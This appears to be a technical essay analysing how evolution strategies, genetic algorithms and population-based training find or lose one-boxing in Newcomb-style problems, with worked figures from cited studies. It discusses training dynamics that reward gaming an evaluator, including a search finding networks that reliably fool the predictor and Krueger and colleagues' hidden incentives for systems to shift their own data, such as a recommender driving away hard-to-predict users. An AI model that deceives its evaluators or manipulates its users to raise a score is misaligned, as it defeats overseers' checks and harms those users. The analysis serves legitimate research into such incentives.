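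The return usually also rewards things besides the choice of boxes. Candidates then differ in many other ways that affect their scores, and these differences add noise to the search's estimate of the slope along u. In a large task, this noise can obscure a modest benefit from one-boxing for a long time. If the slope along u is a tenth of the full gradient's length, the search needs about 400 mirrored pairs before the estimate is twice its standard error, even with exact returns.

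Nobody has measured whether a disposition such as one-boxing depends on few directions in a language model, but there is evidence that some other skills do. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews work in which a small number of directions accounted for most of the gains from fine-tuning, and a result that models can learn mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters. One-boxing seems simpler than mathematics, but a network also has to recognise when it is facing a predictor, which may not be simple.

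### Mirrored pairs and baselines

Mirrored sampling cancels the part of the return that both candidates in a pair share. At θ = 0 with σ = 1, two unpaired candidates scored by raw returns give a slope estimate with a variance of about 38, compared with 10.6 for a mirrored pair. The shared part here is the average return of 7.5. When the candidates are language models, it includes the difficulty of the questions, if both answer the same ones.

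Subtracting the average return of the other candidates also removes the shared part, and it lets every evaluation test a new direction. Kaya and Hashemi tried this *leave-one-out* baseline on blocks of a language model, and it halved the squared error for the same number of evaluations. In Newcomb's problem it would reduce the error by only about 7%, because most of the variance comes from the episodes themselves, which the baseline doesn't affect.

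Halving the error also barely improved the trained models. Kaya and Hashemi found no clear difference in the final result in 13 of 14 comparisons at equal numbers of evaluations. At equal running time, when the time it saved was used for more updates, the leave-one-out version did clearly better in 11 of 14 comparisons. This fits the trade-off between population size and learning rate described above.

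Sharing random numbers is harder when the policy is a language model that writes out its answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when both members of a pair generate new answers, subtracting their scores does not reliably cancel the evaluation noise. Qiu and colleagues avoided this noise by making each candidate always choose its most likely next token. In Newcomb's problem, such candidates would either always one-box or never one-box. A mirrored pair at θ = 0 would then earn 10 and 5 with no error, so one pair would be enough to show which candidate is better.

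This stops working once the centre is well into the two-boxing region. When the centre is three noise scales below the switch, only one candidate in 740 takes one box, so a population of 30 contains such a candidate in about 4% of generations. In the other generations, all candidates tie. If a share f of candidates reaches the better outcome, a population needs about 3/f candidates to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Choosing σ so that one candidate in ten reaches the prize, as advised earlier, therefore requires a population of about 30.

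### Population sizes in practice

Thirty is also the number that Qiu and colleagues used for language models. They contrast it with populations of 10,000 or more in earlier work on far smaller networks, and suggest that the low intrinsic dimension of language models may explain it. (The earlier figure is uncertain. They attribute a population of 10,000 to Salimans and colleagues, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* gives 1,440 as the maximum, which is the number of parallel workers that Salimans and colleagues mention.)

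Smaller populations sometimes work too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* compared populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates on grade-school mathematics. A model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 candidates but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave much more similar results. The smallest model therefore needed the largest population, although the number of parameters alone would suggest the opposite.

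*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that two candidates can be enough with right-or-wrong scoring. Models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters improved with N = 2 when scores were not normalised. With normalisation, training collapsed or the models got worse. The z-scores of two different scores are always +1 and −1, so a tiny accidental difference moves the centre as far as a large one. Ties are also a problem because two candidates with equal scores provide no information. When a small population fails, it is worth checking for both problems before buying more hardware.

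At the other extreme, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* trained a small language model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of two did much worse than larger populations on the same data. The largest population beat a comparable model trained by backpropagation, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A model trained from scratch apparently lacks whatever lets a pretrained model improve with 30 candidates.

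The method behind those runs, EGGROLL, reduces the compute needed per candidate by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, so that a GPU can process many candidates at once. Earlier language-model runs used around a hundred perturbations per update and collected hundreds of answers from each to keep the hardware busy. EGGROLL can use a different perturbation for every answer, and one run fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with 8,192 answers in parallel. This lowers c in the calculation above, but a slow predictor would raise it again because it would have to process thousands of policies per update.

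Population-based training uses far fewer members because each one is a complete training run. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), a population of 16 did slightly better than one of 8.

None of these experiments involved a predictor, and nobody appears to have fine-tuned a language model with an evolution strategy in an environment that responds to its policy. A population of 30 is a reasonable place to start, but in the table above, its fifteen pairs, with δ = 1 and one episode per candidate, point towards two-boxing about 10% of the time from p = 50% and 31% from p = 5%.

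### Mutation and drift in a genetic algorithm

In a genetic algorithm, individuals pass their parameters on to their offspring, so a one-boxer can also disappear by chance. Suppose each individual either always takes one box and earns 10, or always takes both and earns 5. At each step, the algorithm picks a parent with probability proportional to its return and puts a copy of it in the place of a random individual. Biologists call this a Moran process. If one type earns r times as much as the other, a single individual of that type eventually takes over the population with probability

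(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

Here r = 2, which gives almost exactly one half, so about half of new one-boxers leave no lasting descendants, even though they earn twice as much as everyone else. Most of these losses happen early. Whenever the number of one-boxers changes, it rises two times out of three, so a lineage that has grown to five individuals has only a 3% chance of dying out.

The advantage is much weaker if the boxes are a small part of the task. If every individual also earns 100 from other work, the returns are 110 for one-boxing and 105 for two-boxing, and r falls to 1.048. In a population of 30, a new one-boxer then takes over with probability 6%, compared with 3.3% for a mutation that doesn't affect the return. A new two-boxer in a population of one-boxers takes over 1.6% of the time. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends about a fifth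 of its time two-boxing, purely through *drift*, the random change in how common each type is. With 100 individuals, that share falls to about 1%. As a rough rule, selection outweighs drift once N is well above 1/(r − 1), which is 21 here.

Population size also determines how long it takes for a one-boxer to appear. If one in 1,000 children of two-boxing parents takes one box, a population of 30 produces a one-boxer about once every 33 generations. With r = 2, half of these lineages survive, so one that survives appears about once every 67 generations. A population of 10,000 produces about ten one-boxers every generation.

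Mutation can also destroy one-boxing. If a fraction u of a one-boxer's children revert to two-boxing, a rare one-boxing type spreads only when r(1 − u) is greater than 1. For r = 2, it spreads if fewer than half the children revert. For r = 1.048, the limit is about 4.5%, so mutations large enough to produce one-boxing may also make too many children revert for it to spread. Keeping an unaltered elite, as Such and colleagues did, protects a one-boxer from both kinds of loss as long as the algorithm correctly identifies it as the best.

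### Types that compete in a population

Two studies let one-boxing and two-boxing types compete directly. In Albert and Heiner's model, each player meets a randomly chosen predictor who observes the player's type, and evolution favours the one-boxers. One-boxers calculate expected utility using the Backtracking Principle, which takes their own predictability into account, while two-boxers use the Disconnection Principle, which ignores it.

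Models of this kind are called *indirect* because evolution acts on how players decide, and only through that on what they do. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises them for artificially restricting the strategies that players may use. The criticism seems to apply here, because a third type that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would collect both prizes and displace the backtrackers. The result holds only while predictors can tell such an impostor from a real backtracker, as we have assumed throughout this section.

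*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates agents that follow named decision theories. In every generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with higher earners more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A further 0.1% switch to a random type.

The closest match to our problem is the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Topper divided 3,000 agents evenly between causal and functional decision theory, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. By his formulas, the functional agents, who take one box when they see both full, average 9,910 per round, and the causal agents average 1,100. The functional agents took over within 100 generations. They also took over quickly when every agent started out causal, which is unsurprising, since random switching creates one or two functional agents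 per generation and each earns nine times as much as a causal agent. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. Functional agents dominated in three of six runs. In the other three, they presumably judged that two-boxing paid better and behaved like the causal agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 10,000 agents met in random pairs, and each received a signal of its opponent's type that was correct 90% of the time. Functional agents cooperated when the signal indicated another functional agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, which had equal numbers of each type, functional agents earned an average of 6.8 per round, compared with 6.1 for causal agents, which always defected, and 3.1 for agents that always cooperated. When the signal was correct 60% of the time or less, functional agents also always defected and gained no advantage.

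The runs that began with 90% causal agents are more informative about rare types. Functional agents eventually won with mutation switched on, but without it the ratio stayed near nine to one. Topper reports that functional agents began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. If so, higher earnings can't explain how functional agents grew to about half the population. Mutation caused that growth, because it assigned types at random and so kept pushing the groups towards equal numbers. It would not have had this effect in a search where mutations rarely produced cooperators.

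Topper's last game has no predictor. Agents try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at 78% functional and 22% causal agents. Causal agents did worse partly because Topper programmed them to ignore other causal agents when forecasting the average. He concedes that this is a rather shallow model of causal agents.

The same problem affects all three games. Topper wrote each theory's behaviour into the program, including the functional agents' correct assumption that others of their type would choose as they did. The simulations therefore compare the earnings of finished strategies, but don't test whether a search could discover them. A single mutation turned a causal agent into a complete functional one, whereas a network may need many small changes to get from two-boxing to one-boxing. If the predictor responds smoothly to p, each of those changes increases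 earnings. If it responds only above a threshold, the intermediate policies earn less than the policy they came from, and selection removes them.

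## Allowing for a predictor that makes mistakes

A real predictor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that its prediction matches what a candidate does with probability q, and that every candidate either always takes one box or always takes both. A one-boxer then finds the opaque box full with probability q, and a two-boxer with probability 1 − q. Their mean returns are:

One-boxer: qM

Two-boxer: (1 − q)M + m

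The one-boxer earns more on average when

q > 1/2 + m/(2M)

This threshold is 0.75 with Bell and colleagues' payoffs and 0.5005 with payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000. Randomised policies have the same threshold because their return is linear in p between these two values.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, arrived at the same threshold of .5005. When the predictor's reliability is above that, someone who goes by the expected value of each choice takes one box, while Lewis would take both however reliable the predictor was. He concluded that the problem arises even with a very poor predictor.

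Prediction errors also slow the search. With payoffs of 10 and 5, a central difference at θ = 0 with δ = 1 needs about 37 pairs of episodes if the predictor is always right. The number rises to about 110 at q = 0.9 and about 1,050 at q = 0.8, because the advantage of one-boxing shrinks while the noise stays about the same.

### Unequal errors

Many predictors are more accurate on one type than the other, with accuracy q₁ on one-boxers and q₂ on two-boxers. Lewis's condition still applies, since it requires only that the average of q₁ and q₂ exceed 1/2 + m/(2M). For example, a predictor that correctly identifies every two-boxer but only 60% of one-boxers has an average accuracy of 0.8. One-boxers then earn 6 and two-boxers earn 5.

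The average has to give both types equal weight, however common each one is. If 95% of candidates take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 95% of the time. But q₁ is 0 and q₂ is 1, so the average is 0.5 and the predictor doesn't respond to the candidates at all. (The response weight w is q₁ + q₂ − 1.)

### A predictor that works from a few samples

Suppose the predictor simulates the candidate, and each simulation gets the candidate's choice right only 70% of the time. With payoffs of 10 and 5, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, so one simulation is not enough. Whether more simulations help depends on how the predictor combines them. If it fills the box with probability equal to the share of simulations that one-boxed, a one-boxer still gets a full box 70% of the time, however many simulations there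 are. If it takes a majority vote, it is right 78% of the time with three simulations, which is enough, and 84% of the time with five. These figures assume that the simulations err independently, and a vote would not correct a defect that they all share.

Sampling error can even help a search. Take a predictor that wants p to be at least 0.9 but estimates p from ten accurate samples, and so fills the box if nine or more of them one-boxed. The slope of the return in p is then

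900p⁸(1 − p) − 5

This is positive from p = 0.58 to p = 0.994. When the predictor had the exact value of p, a search with narrow noise (σ = 0.1) had to start at about 0.87 to find the prize. Predicting from ten samples instead smooths out the jump, much as wide parameter noise does.

### Lucky two-boxers

All these thresholds concern mean returns. A search that keeps only its top scorers may never act on the mean, because the highest return of all goes to a two-boxer whom the predictor mistook for a one-boxer. Take a population of 1,000, half of each type, with q = 0.9 and one episode per candidate. On average the scores come out like this:

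| Candidate | Prediction | Return | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxer | Wrong | 15 | 50 |
| One-boxer | Right | 10 | 450 |
| Two-boxer | Right | 5 | 450 |
| One-boxer | Wrong | 0 | 50 |

One-boxers average 9 and two-boxers average 6, but the top 50 are all two-boxers. An algorithm that keeps only those 50, which are 5% of the population, loses one-boxing in a single generation. An algorithm that keeps the top 200, or 20%, spreads one-boxing, because 150 of those 200 are one-boxers.

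To find the dividing line, let x be the share of one-boxers and f the fraction that the algorithm keeps. Lucky two-boxers make up (1 − x)(1 − q) of the population. If that is more than f, they take every place. Otherwise one-boxers with a full box fill the places that remain, and the share of two-boxers among the parents is

(1 − x)(1 − q)/f

This is smaller than their old share, 1 − x, exactly when the fraction kept, f, is greater than the error rate, 1 − q. So one-boxing survives only if this condition holds.

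There is an upper limit too. If f is so large that the kept group reaches down to the two-boxers who scored 5, it already contains every one-boxer with a full box, and their share is xq/f. That is an increase only if f is less than q. With q = 0.9, an algorithm that discards just the worst 5% discards only one-boxers, namely those whose box was wrongly left empty. One-boxing therefore spreads when

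1 − q < f < q

When the two error rates differ, the condition becomes 1 − q₂ < f < q₁. The predictor above, with q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 1, never mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer, so even an algorithm that keeps 2% selects one-boxing. If the two accuracies are swapped, the average is still 0.8, but the predictor mistakes 40% of two-boxers for one-boxers, and the algorithm has to keep more than 40% to select one-boxing.

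These conditions don't depend on the exact prizes, because this kind of selection uses only the order of the four outcomes, which stays the same as long as M is larger than m. It can therefore favour one-boxing even when two-boxing pays more on average. At q = 0.6, with M = 10 and m = 5, one-boxers average 6 and two-boxers average 9, but the top half of an evenly divided population of 1,000 contains 300 one-boxers and 200 two-boxers.

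### Re-running the best candidates

The genetic algorithm from Such and colleagues keeps very small fractions. On Atari games it kept 20 of 1,000 individuals and scored each on one episode, so in Newcomb's problem it would need a predictor that is right more than 98% of the time. At q = 0.9 the share of two-boxers would grow fivefold in every generation. Without mutation, a population that was 99% one-boxers would consist entirely of two-boxers after three generations. (In a maze task they kept 61 of 20,000, which would require an accuracy of 99.7%. The maze was deterministic, so a single episode was enough there.)

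Re-running the top ten before naming the elite doesn't help here. In the population of 1,000 above, the top ten all come from the roughly 50 lucky two-boxers, so the extra episodes only compare two-boxers with one another.

If a one-boxer did become the elite, it would usually remain the elite, because last generation's elite takes part in the re-runs and would average about 9, compared with 6 for its rivals. But it would be only one of 20 parents, so about 95% of the population would still take both boxes. The run would then end with a one-boxing elite and a mostly two-boxing population, and the experimenter's conclusion would depend on which of them they examined.

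The re-runs should come before the choice of parents, and they should include more candidates than there are lucky two-boxers. In the same population, the algorithm could re-run the top 200 for five episodes each and choose 20 parents by the new averages alone. It should ignore the first scores because they favored the lucky two-boxers. A two-boxer then needs at least three wrong predictions out of five to beat a one-boxer with five full boxes, which happens less than 1% of the time. On average, 19.6 of the 20 parents are one-boxers. The re-runs take 1,000 episodes, as many as the first round. They also work when one-boxers are rare. If only ten of the 1,000 candidates take one box, they still make up about a quarter of the parents.

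### Ranks

Evolution strategies don't discard candidates, but many of them replace returns with ranks. *EA4LLM* (2025), which trains language models with evolutionary algorithms, gives a typical formula. It sorts the N candidates, numbers them from 0 to N − 1, and turns each number into a weight between −1 and 1:

weight = 2 · rank/(N − 1) − 1

After one episode, a one-boxer has 10 or 0 and a two-boxer has 15 or 5. The one-boxer comes out ahead only with 10 against 5, which requires the predictor to be right about both and so has probability q². In a large population, the average weight of one-boxers minus that of two-boxers is 2q² − 1, whatever the mix of types. Ranks therefore favour one-boxing only if q is above √½, or about 0.707. If the predictor's accuracy differs between the two types, with values q₁ and q₂, then q₁q₂ has to exceed one half.

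With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, raw returns favour one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 0.5005, but ranks favour two-boxing until q reaches about 0.707. At q = 0.7, one-boxers average $700,000 and two-boxers $301,000, but a one-boxer outranks a two-boxer only 49% of the time. Ranking treats all wins as equal, even though the two-boxer wins by only $1,000 when the opaque box is full for both agents, while the one-boxer wins by $999,000 when the predictor is right about both.

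With payoffs of 10 and 5, rank-based and mean-based selection disagree in the opposite direction. When the predictor's accuracy is between 0.707 and 0.75, rank-based selection favors one-boxing, although two-boxing has the higher mean payoff.

Salimans and colleagues used ranks to limit the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training. These are good reasons in most tasks, but in Newcomb's problem the large gaps between returns are the reason to take one box.

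Qiu and colleagues used z-scores and left out ranks to keep the method simple, but suggested that later work could add ranks to improve results. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), both kinds of normalisation are still used for language models. Z-scores keep the gaps between returns in proportion, so in a reasonably large population they have nearly the same threshold as raw returns. With only two candidates, z-scores ignore the size of the gap and have the same threshold as ranks, 0.707. This is another reason not to normalise scores in so small a population, besides the training failures in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*.

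The figure of 0.707 applies to deterministic candidates scored on a single episode. Language models that always choose their most likely next token, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, are deterministic in this sense. For candidates that randomise, suppose the noise is narrow, so that all of them have nearly the same p, and let g be the probability that the opaque box is full. Ranks then push p upwards only if

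2q − 1 > g² + (1 − g)²

At p = 0.5, this requires q above 0.75, whatever the prizes are. At q = 0.9, the search raises p from any starting value above 0.016, but stops at 0.984. Close to p = 1, almost every candidate with a full box has the same score, and one that also takes the second box scores higher than all of them.

### Averaging over episodes

Scoring each candidate on several episodes brings both rules closer to the mean. With the dollar amounts and K episodes each, a one-boxer outranks a two-boxer if its box was full more often, that is, if more than half of the 2K predictions about them were right. At q = 0.6 the probability of this is 36% with one episode and 54% with three, so three episodes are enough to make the one-boxer more likely to rank higher.

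The next table gives the accuracy above which one-boxing spreads among deterministic candidates:

| Episodes averaged | Ranks, $1,000,000 and $1,000 | Ranks, 10 and 5 | Top 2% kept, $1,000,000 and $1,000 | Top 2% kept, 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.736 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.548 | 0.741 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Very many | 0.5005 | 0.75 | 0.5005 | 0.75 |

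For their walking robot, Such and colleagues did average over five episodes, and they kept 625 of 12,500 individuals, or 5%. With payoffs of 10 and 5, that setting would select one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy were above about 0.81, compared with a threshold of 0.95 for single episodes.

An evolution strategy can avoid the extra episodes by using raw returns or z-scores, because its update then follows the mean return even with one episode per candidate. A genetic algorithm that keeps a fixed fraction of its candidates doesn't have this option and has to run the extra episodes.

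Averaging works only if the predictor's errors are independent across episodes. Some networks may have a quirk that makes the predictor misread them every time. A two-boxer with such a quirk earns 15 in every episode, so every selection rule ranks it above a one-boxer, and its offspring may well inherit the quirk. The search has then found a way to deceive the predictor. Re-runs at least reveal the problem, because at q = 0.9 an ordinary two-boxer has only a one in 100,000 chance of scoring 15 five times in a row.

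### A predictor that judges by resemblance

Lewis pointed out that a predictor can be any imperfect replica of the agent, even another person in the same position. Such a predictor is useful to the extent that it resembles the agent. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), two players meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, and each sees a single number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. Each player receives 1 for defecting, plus G if the other cooperates. G corresponds to M in Newcomb's problem, and 1 to m.

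The simplest policy has one parameter, a threshold t, and cooperates if the reported difference is at most t. Suppose the reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Two players with the same t between 0 and 1 then each cooperate with probability t. If one of them lowers its threshold by 0.1, it cooperates 0.2 less often, half because its threshold is lower and half because the other player now looks less similar. The other player cooperates 0.1 less often. The player that lowered its threshold gains 0.2 from cooperating less and loses 0.1G from the other player cooperating less, so it does no better if G is at least 2. Raising the threshold doesn't help either. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium in this case, including t = 1, where both players always cooperate.

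Parameter noise can undo this equilibrium. Take G = 3 and a search centred on t = 0.5. The candidates' expected returns depend on whether their opponent runs the centre or the same candidate:

| Candidate's threshold | Opponent runs the centre | Opponent runs the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Both altered candidates do worse against the centre than the centre does against itself, because the noise makes them look unlike it, but the less cooperative one loses less. An evolution strategy compares candidates with one another, so it estimates a slope of −1 for any G and lowers the threshold until both players always defect. If the program loads the same noisy parameters into both players, the slope is +2 and the search moves towards full cooperation.

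Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game, using gradient steps in which each player in turn adapted to the other. All 26 runs from random starting points ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of these runs settled on partial cooperation. The average utility across all 28 was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection −5. After training, they tested 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of the successful runs, no change improved a network's result against the other player. That is good evidence of a local equilibrium, but as the small example shows, it doesn't guarantee that an evolution strategy would stay there.

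In the threshold game, the size of the error in the similarity measure doesn't affect which levels of cooperation are possible, because players can raise their thresholds in proportion. The shape of the error distribution does matter, because full cooperation is not an equilibrium if the error has no upper limit. With normally distributed errors and G = 2, players cooperate at most half the time. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered players who sometimes succeed in faking a reading of zero. These errors resemble the ones behind lucky two-boxers, and cooperation becomes harder as they become more frequent.

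The predictor also needs a sensible measure of the difference between policies. Comparing parameters directly works badly in a large network. With 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, as in the evolution strategy for the walking robot, nearly every candidate lies between 8.1 and 8.2 from the centre, whatever it would do with the boxes. If the predictor filled the box only for candidates within 8 of a one-boxing centre, it would leave every box empty, and a cutoff of 9 would fill them all. Either way, the prediction doesn't depend on what the candidate does, so the search learns to take both boxes. Oesterheld and colleagues instead compared the networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, so parameter noise counts as a difference only to the extent that it changes those outputs.

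## Population-based training and the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

An agent's previous move can also take the predictor's place. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player's move is the agent's own move from one step earlier. Agents trained to maximize only their current reward learned to defect. When the researchers added population-based training, in which poor performers copy good ones, many agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same.

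Krueger and colleagues were studying, more broadly, systems that change their own data. Suppose a news site rates its recommendation algorithm by how accurately it predicts clicks. The algorithm can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Driving readers away is an example of what they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if causing it would raise the score. The incentive is *hidden* if the training method wouldn't teach the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* otherwise.

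In a realistic task, a learner may ignore an incentive that its training reveals just because the behaviour is hard to learn. The "unit tests" are therefore environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any such incentive. Defection is the desired behaviour, so an agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Someone who wants a search to find one-boxing would want the agent to fail.

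### The game and the learner that defects

The agent observes nothing, not even its own last move, and receives these rewards:

| | Agent now defects | Agent now cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting is always better by 1/2 on the current step, and cooperating is worth 1 on the next. With p now the probability of cooperating, a policy that stays the same earns on average

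p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2

These are the Newcomb payoffs from Bell and colleagues divided by 10, minus 1. The previous move serves as the prediction, so the predictor lags by one round.

The inner learner is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor to 0, so it counts only the current step's reward. The policy is a sigmoid of one parameter, as in the earlier gradient examples. The average update to the log-odds of cooperating is the learning rate times −p(1 − p)/2, which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. If we ignore the randomness in the updates, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 cooperates about 25% of the time after 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and 0.2% of the time with a learning rate of 1. The experiments drew learning rates from this range, and without an outer loop the agents almost always passed the test.

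Raising the discount factor γ, an ordinary training setting, would also produce cooperation. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and adds a discounted reward of γ one step later, so REINFORCE learns to cooperate when γ is above 1/2. No discount factor has a similar effect in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the box before the agent's only move. The experiment therefore shows how selection can affect a learner whose designer deliberately made it short-sighted.

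### Adding the outer loop

The outer loop runs many such learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. Every T steps, it ranks them by their reward on the last step only. The worst 20% then copy the best 20%, as in standard population-based training, with the learning rate as the only hyperparameter.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Agents in large populations often failed the test by cooperating, and both larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons made this more common. The researchers conclude that population-based training produces cooperation in this game only when the population is large enough and the interval is short.

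They attribute the effect of population size to outliers, unusually cooperative learners that the outer loop can copy. The starting parameters come from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of learners begin with p above 0.9. A population of 10 contains at least one such learner 13% of the time, a population of 100 contains one 76% of the time, and a population of 1,000 has about 14. The outer loop never perturbs the parameters, so it depends on cooperators that are already there or that arise from noisy inner updates.

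The interval between comparisons matters because the inner learner keeps moving towards defection during it. Under the average update above, a learner at p = 0.9 with a learning rate of 1 drops to 0.84 after 10 steps and to 0.03 after 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is still at 0.84 after 100 steps. If the interval is long, fast learners have stopped cooperating before the next comparison. Selection may also favour low learning rates because they preserve cooperation for longer.

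### How a score from one step can favour cooperation

It is odd that this works at all. The outer loop sees only the last step's reward, and on any single step defecting pays more. The answer lies in how often a learner with a given p gets each reward, if it made both the previous move and the current one:

| Previous move, current move | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | p(1 − p) |
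| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | p² |
| Defect, defect | −1/2 | (1 − p)² |
| Defect, cooperate | −1 | p(1 − p) |

The highest reward, 1/2, goes to learners that have just switched to defecting, much like the lucky two-boxers of the previous section. But every policy is as likely to earn the lowest reward, −1, as the highest, so the learners copied for earning 1/2 are on average no different from those overwritten for earning −1. If these two groups don't fill the top and bottom fifths, selection favours cooperation, because the remaining places at the top go to learners that cooperated twice and those at the bottom go to learners that defected twice.

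With the experiment's starting parameters, p(1 − p) averages 0.207, so learners with the highest reward fill the whole top fifth and selection pushes p in almost no consistent direction. Selection gains a direction as policies move closer to p = 0 or p = 1. If most learners have fallen to p = 0.1 and a few are still at 0.9, each of those few is in the top fifth 90% of the time and in the bottom fifth about 9% of the time. Their number therefore grows by roughly 80% per comparison until there are too many of them to fit in the top fifth.

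Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms for this cooperation. The first is a longer horizon, since an outer loop that evaluates learners after several steps can favor actions whose benefit arrives later. The second is a correlation between a learner's policy and the state its own previous action produced. They describe this informally as the outer loop acting as if it reasoned that a learner cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so its reward should be higher. The second mechanism is needed because some populations learned to cooperate even at T = 1, where the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner learner's.

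Their worked example for T = 1 has five learners that always cooperate, until one switches to defecting. They follow it for two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. Continuing the arithmetic gives a different ending:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 2 |
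| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 3 |

Defection gains one extra learner, because the copy enters a game in which the last move was to cooperate, but it then dies out, and from step 6 all five learners cooperate. This supports the paper's point better than a repeating cycle would. Step 4 also shows that cooperators face a handicap at T = 1, since a fresh copy can earn −1 because it inherited a defector's last move.

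The response weight, as used for other predictors, is zero at T = 1, because changing a learner's policy just before the scored step can't change its earlier move. An evolution strategy that drew fresh noise for every one-step evaluation would learn to defect, because the noise is independent of the previous move and the only effect of cooperating is to lower the scored reward by 1/2. Population-based training keeps the same learners from one comparison to the next, so each policy stays paired with the state it created. The search credits the policy with a reward that the same policy earned earlier, which resembles the mistake in the smoking lesion. Here the mistake raises the long-run average reward from −1/2 towards 0.

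### Two controls

To separate the effect of copying from that of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop. It adjusted the parameters to increase the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation now appeared only when T was above 1, so a longer horizon can produce cooperation without copying.

The earlier formula for a lagging predictor agrees with this. With a lag of one step, M = 1 and m = 1/2, the slope in p over T steps is

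(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

This is −1/2 at T = 1, zero at T = 2 and 4 at T = 10. The inner updates over the same stretch push in the opposite direction with strength T/2. At equal learning rates the inner updates would be slightly stronger, so the outer loop has to take larger steps than the inner one.

The other control had no outer loop. It was a Q-learner with discount 0 that explored 10% of the time and estimated each action's value by its average past reward. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the first five runs, and in a larger set it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues ran some of these experiments for 50,000 steps, and the cooperation persisted.

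A learner that values single actions can end up mostly cooperating because repeated defection soon lowers the average reward for defecting, so the learner keeps switching back. In the cooperative runs, the value estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. Each time the learner starts to defect, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 per step until it stops. Its first cooperative move afterwards earns −1, and later ones earn 0. For defections to average −0.07, a spell of defecting must last about 2.3 steps, and for cooperative moves to average the same, a cooperative spell must last about 14. These lengths imply that the learner cooperates 86% of the time, which fits the observed behavior.

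This doesn't contradict the theorem that value-based learners converge only to ratifiable policies, because the learner never converges to a policy. Bell and colleagues note that action frequencies can converge even when the policy does not.

The Q-learning result is also fragile. Krueger and colleagues got it only when they started the learner with an invented memory of defecting twice in a row, for a reward of −1/2, and with a cooperative first state. Without that start, the learner always ended up defecting. The result shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but an ordinary Q-learner is unlikely to learn to cooperate in this environment.

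### A prediction task with the same incentive

The other unit test is a supervised learning problem in which the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is 0, but if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will have no variance on the next step and will be trivial to predict. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error of the second number, so it lowers the long-run error whenever the variance it removes from the first exceeds 0.25.

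Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity because each update is based on the error on the current step. Learners often did exploit it under population-based training with a large population. A learner that guesses above 0.5 now probably also did so one step ago, which lowered its current error. The effect therefore doesn't depend on games or reinforcement learning.

### Context swapping

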